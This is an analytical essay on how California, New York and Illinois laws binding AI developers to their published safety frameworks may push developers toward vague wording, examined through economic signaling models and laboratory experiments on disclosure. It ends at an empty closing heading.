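# Legal liability, vague AI safety frameworks and what they reveal about developers

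## Safety frameworks, the laws that bind developers to them, and the question of who is careful

A safety framework is a document that explains how an AI developer assesses and manages severe risks from its models, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, attacking computer networks on its own, or escaping its developer's control. The major developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

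A sentence that once described a company's intentions can therefore now lead to a fine. A lawyer who reviews the draft before publication has an obvious reason to advise the company to write less that anyone could hold it to. If every developer takes that advice, careful and careless companies may publish much the same text, and outsiders would lose one of their few ways to tell them apart. This outcome is far from obvious, though, because a penalty for broken promises could just as well deter only the companies that were going to break them.

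### What a framework contains and why outsiders read it

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals and found four obligations in all of them: adopt a framework, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, with redactions if needed. In a typical framework, the developer names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold, meaning a level of that capability at which the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The developer tests new models against the threshold and, if one crosses it, adds safeguards, such as limits on what the model will answer or tighter security around its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Someone inside the company then reviews the results and decides whether to release the model.

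Outsiders can see almost nothing that matters in this sequence, such as how hard the testers tried or whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the California law into practice, starts from the same difficulty. The companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and governments risk entrenching bad policy if they act before they have evidence, but risk serious harm if they wait.

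People read a developer's safety framework for clues about how careful the developer is. A hospital choosing a supplier would want to know which developers take precautions when nobody is watching. So would an engineer comparing job offers, an investor, a regulator deciding whom to examine first, and a rival deciding whether it can slow down without falling too far behind. A framework helps these readers only if careful and careless developers would write different ones.

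### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Under the enacted text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. These include its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its weights, its response to incidents, and the risks from models that it uses only internally. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable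 and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The list of topics sets no standard for any of them. The developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, and how precisely to describe them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach on the usual grounds that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California still faces as it implements the law.

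A developer may also change its framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that regrets a specific commitment can therefore rewrite it, but must publicly explain why.

A separate provision prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

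This exemption applies only to the ban on false statements, not to the duty to comply. Suppose a developer honestly promises 30 days of outside testing before each release and then, for reasons most people would accept, allows only 12. The developer has still failed to follow its own framework, which the act lists as a separate ground for a penalty. Good reasons might reduce the fine, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the developer would still be in breach.

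The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A developer's total exposure is greater than $1 million for two reasons. The act doesn't say how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a test skipped for five models would count as one violation or five. The act also preserves every remedy under other laws, so a customer or shareholder suing under another statute could cite the published framework as evidence.

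SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026, as the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes. California gained two new auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, from the legislative session that ended on August 31, 2026. The laws, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts among the most discussed of the session, create a system of independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, but that is not yet law.

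### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. Most of the act closely follows California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The two laws also differ in how much room they leave for vagueness. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York, according to the State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), asks it to describe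 "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The new office could settle by rule how much detail that means, or a court could settle it in a dispute. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, 2026.

Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later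 ones. Only the state's Attorney General can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors check each developer against its own published standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). A developer that has promised nothing definite may therefore give its auditor very little to fail it on.

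The European Union relies on a voluntary Code of Practice under its AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance with the act by other means. Those who sign the chapter on safety and security commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework with more specific content than the American laws require. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, this content includes estimates of when models might exceed the highest risk tiers and descriptions of the developer's criteria for accepting a risk. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

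### Four ways to write one commitment

None of the three state laws dictates the wording of a commitment, and the wording matters a great deal. The table gives four versions of a promise about cyberattacks that a hypothetical developer might make. The right-hand column is based on a scenario in which the developer then released a model after 12 days of outside testing, during which the model broke into five practice networks.

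| Wording | The commitment | Has the developer broken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "Before any release, an outside firm will have at least 30 days to test whether the model can break into 20 practice networks without human help. If it breaks into more than two, we will not release it." | Yes, twice: too few days, and too many networks. |
| General | "We test our models thoroughly for dangerous cyber capabilities before release and apply appropriate safeguards." | Hard to say. The dispute would be over "thoroughly" and "appropriate". |
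| Hedged | "Where practicable, we aim to give an outside firm 30 days to test the model on 20 practice networks, and we would not generally expect to release a model that breaks into more than two." | Probably not. The developer can reply that 30 days was impracticable and that this release was an exception. |
| Discretionary | "Before any release, our safety committee will review the results of cyber testing and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable." | No, provided the committee met and decided. |

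Wording is specific if an outsider could later tell whether the developer followed it. The other three versions are vague, because so many courses of conduct would satisfy them that a breach is hard to show. The hedged version still shows the figures the developer has in mind, and a reader can compare them with a rival's. The discretionary version has no figures, but it commits the company to a procedure, so a company whose committee never met would be in breach. The general version reveals the least, since a developer that uses it might have a strict testing program or almost none.

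A careful developer may want the room that a vague safety framework leaves, just as a careless one does, so vagueness alone does not show which kind of developer wrote it. A careful developer may suspect that testing whether a model can break into practice networks will be a poor guide to real danger in a year's time, and may not want to commit to a test it expects to abandon. CSIS makes a similar point about the light-touch frameworks that industry favors. Companies that endorse them may want room to make their own decisions, and do not necessarily want to minimize safety measures.

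### Hidden types and signals

Economists call a fact about someone that others care about but cannot observe a "hidden type". The reasoning here is easier to follow with only two types of developer: careful ones, who take the precautions that outsiders want, and careless ones, who do not. Real companies fall somewhere between, and a single company may guard its weights well but test its models badly.

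A signal is an observable choice from which readers infer a developer's hidden type, here careful or careless. The wording of a framework can be a signal only if the two types have different reasons for choosing it. Suppose specific wording adds little work for a careful developer, which was going to run the 30 days of tests anyway, but a careless developer that adopted it would have to start testing properly or risk being caught. Then the careful developer may publish the specific version while the careless one does not imitate it. If this outcome is stable, economists call it a separating equilibrium, because the two types publish different texts and readers can tell them apart.

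In a pooling equilibrium, both types of developer publish the same kind of text, so reading it doesn't change a reader's estimate of how likely a developer is to be careful. That estimate still depends on the share of careful developers the reader already assumed. In both cases, "stable" means that no developer would do better by switching to the other kind of text on its own, given how readers would interpret the switch. Pooling does not require anyone to lie, since two companies could publish the same accurate but uninformative sentence about their safety committees.

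### The argument to test

In these terms, the worry about liability is an argument with six steps:

1. Before the law enforced them, frameworks revealed something about care, because careful developers tended to write more specific ones.
2. Legal liability makes specific wording more costly, since a definite promise is easier to break and easier to prove broken.
3. Liability raises this cost for careful developers too, and not only for careless ones.
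4. Both types therefore hedge.
5. Readers then learn less from a framework about who wrote it.
6. A developer that stays specific while its rivals hedge loses ground to them.

Whether a vague framework is evidence of carelessness depends largely on whether liability also burdens careful developers. If the expected penalty fell only on companies that never meant to keep their word, specific promises would be harder to fake. Only careless developers would hedge, so readers would learn more from a framework than they did before the law. SB 53's exemption for honest and reasonable statements and its fines that scale with severity both favor careful developers. But its duty to comply has no exemption for honest failures, and a company that tests 30 models a year under specific rules has many chances to fail despite trying to comply.

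The first step also needs scrutiny, because readers can lose information only if the frameworks contained it. California's legislature found in 2025 that developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", and it treated the unevenness as a defect to fix. Uneven reporting gives readers at least some basis for picking out the careful companies, which identical documents would not. But frameworks may differ for reasons unrelated to care, such as the size of the safety team or the temperament of the general counsel.

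Unlike the others, the claim about losing ground explains why hedging would last once it had begun. If that claim were false, a single careful developer could publish a definite framework and win over the customers and staff who had been waiting for one.

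## What readers can infer from vague wording when no law enforces it

If no court or regulator would enforce a framework, how much readers could learn from it depends mostly on whether anyone can check it. Economists have analyzed two pure cases. In cheap talk, the writer can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it. In verifiable disclosure, the writer may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because readers can check whatever the writer discloses. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into these two groups. A safety framework has features of both, and in either case developers can end up writing vaguely even without legal advice to do so.

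### Why cheap talk turns vague

Some claims tell readers nothing, whatever their wording. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, an employer asks applicants how good they are and learns nothing, because everyone claims to be good. According to *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007), claims like these can be informative only if senders differ in the response they want from the reader. If careful and careless developers both want as much trust as they can get, the result is a pooling equilibrium even with no law involved, in which every framework includes "We take safety extremely seriously" and readers learn nothing from it.

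Real developers may not want unlimited trust, though. A hospital that overestimates a developer's precautions may use its model where it shouldn't, then publicly blame the developer when something goes wrong. An engineer who joined for the safety culture may quit after finding there isn't one. So a developer could reasonably want readers to overrate it somewhat, but not hugely.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed this kind of partial conflict in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the simplest version of their model, applied here to frameworks, a developer's level of care lies between 0 and 1, and every level is equally likely. Only the developer knows its level. After reading the framework, readers choose how much to trust the developer, on the same scale. They want their trust to match the developer's care, and their loss is the square of the gap. The developer wants trust that exceeds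 its care by a fixed amount *b*, called the bias, and its loss is the square of the gap between the trust it wants and the trust it gets. With *b* = 1/20, every developer wants to seem slightly more careful than it is.

Readers cannot rely on exact statements even when the conflict is this small. If they believed exact figures, a developer at 0.40 would announce 0.45. Readers who caught on would subtract 0.05, so the developer would announce 0.50 instead, and so on. Broad statements can still be credible because they rule out small exaggerations. A developer that must choose between "moderate" and "high" may choose "moderate" because "high" would earn it much more trust than it wants.

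The model also determines where the boundaries between messages must fall. Suppose each message covers a range of care levels. Readers who see the message know only the range, so they set their trust at its midpoint. A developer exactly on the boundary between two ranges must like both midpoints equally, or developers near it would switch messages. Let the lower range have length *L* and the upper range length *U*. The lower midpoint is *L*/2 below the boundary, the upper midpoint is *U*/2 above it, and the trust this developer wants is *b* above it. For both midpoints to be equally far from what it wants,

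*L*/2 + *b* = *U*/2 − *b*, which gives *U* = *L* + 4*b*.

With a bias of 1/20, each range must therefore be 1/5 longer than the one below it. Three ranges have lengths *x*, *x* + 1/5 and *x* + 2/5, which must add up to 1, so *x* is 2/15 and the boundaries fall at 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth range will not fit because, even if the lowest range shrank to nothing, the other three would need 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5, which is more than 1. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives the same kind of limit for the mirror-image case, where the reader wants the higher response.

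| Message | Care levels of the developers that send it | Readers' trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
| Middle | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| High | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

The most flattering message is also the vaguest. More than half of all developers send it, so readers cannot tell the most careful developer from one slightly below the middle of the scale. Even so, the three messages reduce readers' average squared error from 0.083 with no information to 0.016.

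The more the two sides' interests conflict, the fewer distinct messages a developer can send. Even two ranges require the upper one to be 4*b* longer than the lower, which is impossible once the bias *b* reaches 1/4, so at or above that level readers learn nothing from what a developer writes. Crawford and Sobel proved that cheap talk in general takes this form of broad ranges, and that readers do better as the two sides' interests get closer, provided both sides settle on the most informative outcome available.

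Vagueness can therefore arise without legal liability. In this model, every statement is vague even though nobody faces a penalty for a false statement and nobody makes one. A vague framework published after SB 53 took effect might have been just as vague without the law.

Both sides might also settle on a worse outcome, in which the sender's message contains no information and the reader ignores it. Sobel notes that this outcome always exists. If nobody reads frameworks for information, developers have no reason to put any in, and readers are then right not to look. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarizes work that gives grounds for expecting better. In that work, the most informative outcome is the one that survives when lying leaves senders slightly worse off, or when a few senders are always honest and a few readers always believe them. A few developers that mean what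 they write could therefore be enough to keep people reading.

Clearer language may not always be better. Blume and colleagues added random errors to the Crawford-Sobel model, so that messages sometimes arrived garbled, and found that a small amount of error could benefit both sides for almost every level of bias. They retell an older example of Roger Myerson's that shows why. A sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and sends it in only one of two situations. When no pigeon comes, the reader can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would have failed. A phrase like "appropriate safeguards", which different readers understand differently, might have a somewhat similar effect. But the gain depends on the right amount of error, and there is no particular reason to expect lawyers' drafting to produce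 that amount.

### Why silence about checkable facts should give a developer away

The reasoning changes when readers can verify what a developer discloses. Suppose an outside firm tests each developer's model on 20 practice networks and issues a signed report of how many the model broke into. The developer can publish or withhold the report but cannot alter it. Suppose also that readers consider every result from 0 to 20 equally likely and prefer lower ones.

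If readers assumed an average result of 10 for any developer that kept quiet, every developer with 9 or fewer break-ins would gain by publishing. The silent developers would then be those with 10 to 20, whose average is 15, so those with 10 to 14 would publish too. That leaves 15 to 20, with an average of 17.5, so those with 15, 16 or 17 would also publish. The process continues until only the developer with 20 break-ins has nothing to gain from publishing, so readers are right to assume the worst of any developer that withholds its result. Economists call this unraveling, and the idea goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

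Vague disclosure fails for the same reason. If a developer reports "fewer than half", skeptical readers conclude that its model broke into nine networks, the worst result that fits, because the developer could have reported a lower figure if it had one. When claims can't be verified, as in cheap talk, readers instead assume the average result among developers that would send the same vague message. How harshly readers should treat vague wording therefore depends on whether the writer could have proved something more definite.

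The unraveling can stop for three reasons, one of which is that disclosure may hurt the developer. The report might show attackers what the model is good at, or show rivals how the developer tests. Liability for false or broken statements is another such harm. If publishing hurt a developer as much as being thought to have two more break-ins, developers with 17 or more would stay silent. If it hurt as much as being thought to have five more, those with 11 or more would stay silent. As the harm grows, developers with fewer break-ins also stay silent, so readers can conclude less from silence.

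Readers may also not know whether the developer has anything to disclose, a possibility that Ronald Dye analyzed in 1985. Suppose that half of all developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Developers with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for them. In the 20-network example, those with 12 or more break-ins would stay silent, and readers would estimate 11.8 break-ins for any silent developer, the average across those that never ran the test and those concealing their results. Readers would therefore greatly underestimate a model that broke into all 20 networks. Outsiders seldom know which tests an AI developer has run, so this obstacle matters a good deal for frameworks.

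The remaining condition for unraveling is that readers are skeptical enough, and they may not be. They have to work out why a developer might be vague, and then how other readers' skepticism affects what other developers do. Experiments can test whether real people reason this way.

### How far readers discount vagueness in the laboratory

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) tested the unraveling argument on 158 people in Munich. In each of 15 rounds, a sender learned a number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and a receiver tried to guess it. The experimenters rewarded receivers for guessing accurately and senders when the guess was high. Senders could not lie. In one version of the game they could disclose any range that contained their number, and in the other they had to disclose the exact number or nothing. After every round, both players saw the true number and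 the guess.

Most senders quickly learned to spin their numbers. A sender with a 3 typically disclosed "3 to 5", which was true and sounded better than 3. A fully skeptical receiver would guess the bottom of the range, and a fully naive one would guess the middle. With each range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average guess after a vague message or silence was 0.25, while the true number averaged 0.13. For "2 to 5", that would mean guessing 2.75 when the true number averaged about 2.4.

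Receivers therefore discounted vagueness heavily, but not fully. Deversi and colleagues classified 57 percent of receivers as sophisticated, meaning that they hardly ever guessed the middle, and the rest as naive. Guesses improved with experience, falling from an average of 0.32 in the first five rounds to 0.19 in the last five, but they were still too high at the end.

Senders disclosed in 75 percent of rounds when they could be vague but in only 51.5 percent when they had to be exact, mainly because those with low numbers chose silence. Requiring exact disclosure improved naive receivers' guesses by about a quarter of a point on the 0-to-5 scale. Sophisticated receivers did slightly worse, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Across all receivers, the improvement was distinguishable from chance only when the comparison was limited to the 70 percent of interactions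 in which senders followed their best strategy. Banning vague wording therefore seems to help mostly naive readers.

Other experiments differ on how far unraveling goes. According to Deversi and colleagues' review, three studies between 1989 and 2003 found that unraveling was complete after enough repetition, but those games had several receivers and auctions, which could also explain the result. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simpler game, which became the model for the exact-disclosure version in Munich, and found that senders withheld bad news and receivers interpreted their silence too generously. Li and Schipper (2020), whose subjects played both sender and receiver, found somewhat more sophisticated reasoning in both roles.

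*Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010) examined vagueness in an experiment where subjects could also lie. The 96 subjects played 21 rounds in pairs, each deciding whether to contribute to a shared project. Only the leader in each pair knew whether the project's return was 0, 0.75 or 1.5. The leader moved first and, in two of the experiment's three versions, also sent a message about the return. The follower saw the leader's move and any message before deciding. When the return was 0.75, their interests conflicted. Each earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a follower who let the leader contribute alone earned 100. The leader therefore wanted the follower to believe that the return was 1.5.

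Many people seem to prefer being vague to lying, even when neither is penalized. When the return was 0.75 and leaders had to name a single figure, they lied in more than 70 percent of cases. In 43 percent of cases, they claimed it was 1.5 and contributed. That share fell to 18 percent when leaders could also send vague messages, and about 30 percent of them said "0.75 or 1.5" or sent a blank message.

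Leaders usually announced a return of 1.5, so a vague message suggested a lower return and should have discouraged followers from contributing. Leaders who contributed said "0.75 or 1.5" on only 15 occasions, and the return was 1.5 on two of them, so followers could expect to lose by contributing. They still contributed 71 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent after a blank message and 87 percent after a claim of 1.5, and these differences were not statistically significant. Fifteen occasions provide little evidence, and contributing after a blank message roughly broke even. More tellingly, 74 percent of followers contributed even when a leader who had contributed admitted that the return was 0.75, compared with 33 percent when vague messages were unavailable. Followers apparently stopped paying attention to what leaders said and copied what they did.

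Regulators and large investors have more at stake than the Munich subjects, who were students playing for a few euros, and can hire people to read skeptically. But the subjects learned to discount vagueness because they saw the true number after every round, whereas someone who reads that a developer applies "appropriate safeguards" may never find out what the safeguards were. The developer also has professional drafters. Readers probably do mark down a vague framework, but many of them don't mark it down enough.

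### Promises and facts in the same document

A framework mixes statements that readers can check with statements they can't. Readers can check "We have hired an outside firm to test our models" if the firm is willing to confirm it. They can't check "We are committed to responsible development," which any developer could write. Most of the important sentences are promises, which are harder to classify. When a developer promises 30 days of outside testing before each release, there is nothing yet to verify, so a careless developer can write that sentence as easily as a careful one.

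A developer that makes a specific promise accepts that others may be able to check it later. If it promises a testing firm 30 days with a model before release, the firm will know by release whether it got 30 days or 12. If a shortfall becomes public, the developer loses credibility even when no law applies. Promising only that a committee will decide carries much less of this risk.

All three obstacles to the unraveling argument apply here, so readers cannot conclude that a developer must be careless if it declines to volunteer specific wording. Specific wording reduces flexibility for careful developers too. Dye's problem appears in a new form, because outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that has no definite test in mind from one that has a test and doesn't want to be held to it. And if many readers give vague text more credit than it deserves, a careful developer gains less by being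 specific.

Vague wording in a framework that no law enforces is some evidence that the developer is careless, but not enough to assume the worst. The evidence is stronger when the developer has less excuse for being vague. If three rivals with similar models have all named a number of testing days, a fourth can hardly claim that nobody knows what number to name. Refusing to set a threshold for a danger that no one can yet measure is much weaker evidence.

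### One text for several audiences

The discussion so far has assumed a single reader, but regulators, investors, customers, staff and rivals all read the same framework. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that addressing more than one audience at once can make a statement more or less credible. In its model, a sender knows which of two situations holds, and each of two audiences chooses between two responses. If the sender would be honest with each audience in private, it will also be honest with both in public. It may also be honest in public when it would not be honest with one or both in private, because its temptations to lie can cancel out.

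A developer may face a regulator that wants caution and investors that want quick releases. In private, careful and careless developers alike would tell the regulator that testing comes first and tell investors that testing will never delay a launch, so neither claim would be credible. In public, the developer has to choose one claim. If a careful developer cares more about the regulator's good opinion, and a careless one more about the investors', each will choose the true claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a company that would like bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

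Publication can instead make a developer less candid. A developer might privately admit to a regulator that its cyber tests are weak if it expected help rather than punishment. In a public framework, the same admission would reach customers, rivals and anyone hoping to misuse the model, so the developer writes something bland. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and they suggest that letters of recommendation are less honest when their subject will read them. The risk grows when there are more than two possible situations. McLean (2008) extended the model to three types of sender and found cases in which honest talk worked with the audiences in private but no public statement was credible.

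A sender may also prefer to reveal nothing even when its audiences would believe what it said. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted and wants to keep both. If both will stay as long as they have a decent chance, the boss does best by giving no hint. A developer is in the same position if the regulator leaves it alone unless it looks careless and investors fund it unless it looks slow. A vague framework then keeps both content, which suits a careful developer as well as a careless one. The incentive disappears, at least in the two-response model, if both audiences, told nothing, would act on the same belief about the developer. A sender who can be credible then always does at least as well by telling them the truth.

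California requires developers to publish the framework itself, so they cannot choose to keep it private. Publication makes it harder for a developer to promise regulators caution while promising investors speed. But it also exposes any frank account of the developer's weaknesses to the readers the developer would least like to tell.

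## When liability separates the two types and when it makes both hedge

When broken promises carry no penalty, a careless developer can copy whatever a careful one writes. Liability might make specific promises too expensive for careless developers to copy, but it might also make them too expensive for careful developers. Which happens depends on how much each type expects to lose by being specific. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s.

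### Why a signal has to cost the types different amounts

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models employers who cannot tell how productive applicants are. In its main example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but *y* units of it cost a less productive worker *y* in money and effort and a more productive worker *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *m* units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip the education if 2 − *m* is less than 1, and more productive workers get it if 2 − *m*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any *m* between 1 and 2. Employers then find that every educated worker is worth 2, so they have no reason to change what they pay.

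Education reveals productivity here only because it is harder for less productive workers. If it were equally hard for both groups, both would make the same choice. The general form of this requirement is called the single-crossing condition. As Kreps and Sobel (1994) define it in their handbook chapter *Signalling*, the condition holds if, whenever a lower type would accept a more demanding signal in return for a better response, any higher type would strictly prefer to do so. A warranty on a used car usually meets the condition, because another month of cover costs the seller of a good car less. Kreps and Sobel warn that the condition is not natural in models of litigation, so it should not be taken for granted when the cost comes from lawsuits.

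Signaling requires a difference in cost, but Spence showed that this may not be enough. If workers could get only one unit of education or three, one unit would not set the more productive workers apart, and three would cost those workers more than they gained. Even successful signaling can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are more productive, everyone earns 1.5 without signaling. With signaling, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

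### Penalties for exaggeration

Liability for false statements can give words this kind of cost. Navin Kartik's 2009 paper, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model. If we apply the paper's worked example to frameworks, the developer claims a level of care and incurs a cost that grows with the square of any exaggeration. That cost might be a guilty conscience, the work of faking evidence, or a penalty if an audit exposes the lie.

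Suppose the developer's bias is 1/20 and the penalty for an exaggeration is a quarter of the loss from an equally large error in trust. Under Kartik's formulas, a developer at 0.40 claims to be at 0.59. Readers expect the inflation and correctly infer 0.40. If the developer told the truth, it would do worse, because readers would infer 0.23. Near the top of the scale there is no room left to exaggerate, so the most careful fifth of developers all claim to be perfect and readers cannot tell them apart. Developers' claims are still far more informative than the three broad messages that cheap talk allows with the same bias. A heavier penalty brings claims closer to the truth, although some developers at the top always make the same claim.

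Developers can avoid the penalty by using vague wording. In an extension of Kartik's model, a vague statement is a lie only if it is false on its most favorable reading, so almost any developer could say "We test our models thoroughly" without penalty. Developers gain nothing from such statements in this extension only because readers assume the lowest level of care that the words allow. The Munich experiment suggests that many real readers are less skeptical.

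The standard version of Kartik's model also leaves out a risk that matters for frameworks, because it attaches no penalty to true statements. A developer that makes a sincere promise may still be penalized if it breaks the promise through bad luck or is falsely accused of breaking it. Liability can therefore make specific wording risky for careful developers too.

### A model of specific and vague frameworks

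A simpler model shows when this cost makes careful developers hedge. Its figures are all invented, and they stand for millions of dollars.

A developer is careful with probability *p* = 0.6 and careless otherwise, and only the developer knows which. It publishes either a specific framework or a vague one. Readers then judge how likely it is to be careful and reward it in proportion, through contracts, investment, job applications and lighter scrutiny. The reward is *R* = 100 if they are certain it is careful, 60 if they put the chance at 0.6, and 0 if they are certain it is careless.

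Vague wording is free. Specific wording costs

*c* = *k* + *qF*,

where *k* = 5 is the value of the lost flexibility, *q* is the chance that a court or regulator finds the developer in breach, and *F* = 200 is everything the developer would lose as a result, including legal costs and lost business. Only *q* differs between the types. A careful developer's *q* is above zero because it may miss a deadline for good reasons or lose a case that it should have won. A careless developer's *q* is below one because some breaches never come to light. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) allow for similar errors in an extension of their model of contracts, *Contractibility Design*, in which an arbitrator may find against a party that complied or clear one that did not.

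Consider first the outcome in which only careful developers are specific. A specific framework then earns 100 minus its cost, and a vague one earns nothing. Careful developers will stay specific if their cost is at most 100, and careless developers will stay vague if theirs is at least 100. Separation therefore requires

careful cost ≤ *R* ≤ careless cost.

If both types are vague instead, readers learn nothing and each developer earns *Rp* = 60. Whether any developer switches to a specific framework depends on how readers would interpret the first one. If they would take it as proof of carelessness, nobody will publish one, however little it costs. That belief could keep both types vague indefinitely, but it may be unreasonable.

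In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test for unreasonable beliefs, the intuitive criterion, in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Under this test, readers who see an unexpected message should rule out any type that could not gain by sending it, even with the most favorable reasonable response. If one of the remaining types would then be sure to gain by sending the message, the equilibrium fails the test.

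In this model, a developer with a specific framework gets at most 100, when readers are certain it is careful. Leaving the vague pool means giving up 60, so a developer can gain by leaving only if being specific costs it less than 40. If the careless cost is above 40 and the careful cost is below it, readers should conclude that any specific framework comes from a careful developer. Careful developers can expect this, so they leave and the pool collapses. If the careful cost is at least *R*(1 − *p*) = 40, a careful developer would not gain by leaving even if readers were certain it was careful, so the vague pool survives. The pool also survives if both costs are below 40, because readers then cannot rule out that a specific framework comes from a careless developer.

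### Five kinds of enforcement

The outcome depends on how large the loss is and how well enforcement distinguishes the two types. In each pair of figures below, the careful developer's figure comes first.

| Enforcement | Chance of a breach finding | Loss *F* | Cost of being specific | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Irrelevant | 0 | 5 and 5 | Text reveals nothing |
| Accurate | 0.05 and 0.60 | 200 | 15 and 125 | Types separate |
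| Error-prone | 0.30 and 0.60 | 200 | 65 and 125 | Types separate or both hedge |
| Reversed | 0.30 and 0.15 | 200 | 65 and 35 | Both hedge |
| One fine only | Any | 1 | Between 5 and 6 | Text reveals nothing |

With no penalty, either type can copy the other. If readers trusted specific frameworks, a careless developer would give up 5 to gain 100. Both types might be vague, or both might be specific if readers regarded vague developers as careless. In the second case, every developer would give up 5 and readers would still learn nothing. Spence found the same possibility in education, where a job requirement can persist even though it conveys no information about the people who meet it. Readers could learn a little if developers chose their wording at random. They could then think a developer with a specific framework five percentage points more likely to be careful than one with a vague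 framework, which would just offset the 5 given up.

When enforcement is accurate, liability separates the two types. A careful developer earns 85 by being specific and 60 by staying in the vague pool, while a careless developer that copied the careful one would lose 25. The pool fails the intuitive criterion because only a careful developer could gain by leaving it. In this case, liability makes frameworks more informative than they would be with no law.

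Under error-prone enforcement, honest failures and wrongful findings raise the careful developer's cost to 65. The types can still separate, because 65 is below 100 and the careless developer's cost of 125 is above it. But they can also pool on vague wording, and both prefer this because each earns 60 in the pool, whereas separating earns the careful developer 35 and the careless one nothing. Since both types are vague in the pool, vague wording there is no evidence of carelessness.

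Enforcement could even fall harder on careful developers, for example if they kept detailed records of their own lapses and careless ones kept none. A careful developer could then earn at most 35 by leaving the vague pool, and a careless one could earn up to 65. Only the careless developer has any reason to leave, so under the intuitive criterion, readers should treat a specific framework as a sign of carelessness. The only stable outcome is for both types to hedge. Careful developers cannot set themselves apart by being specific, because careless ones can copy them and face less liability.

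California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would raise the cost of being specific from 5 to at most 6. A careless developer would pay 6 to earn 100, so a single fine cannot separate the types. It also cannot explain why a developer willing to be specific at a cost of 5 would become vague. Even if careless developers faced a 60 percent chance of a breach finding, *F* would have to reach about 158 to deter them from copying. If liability explains a move toward vagueness, developers must fear something much larger than one fine, such as many violations at once, private lawsuits or the loss of major customers.

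### Which outcome prevails when both are possible

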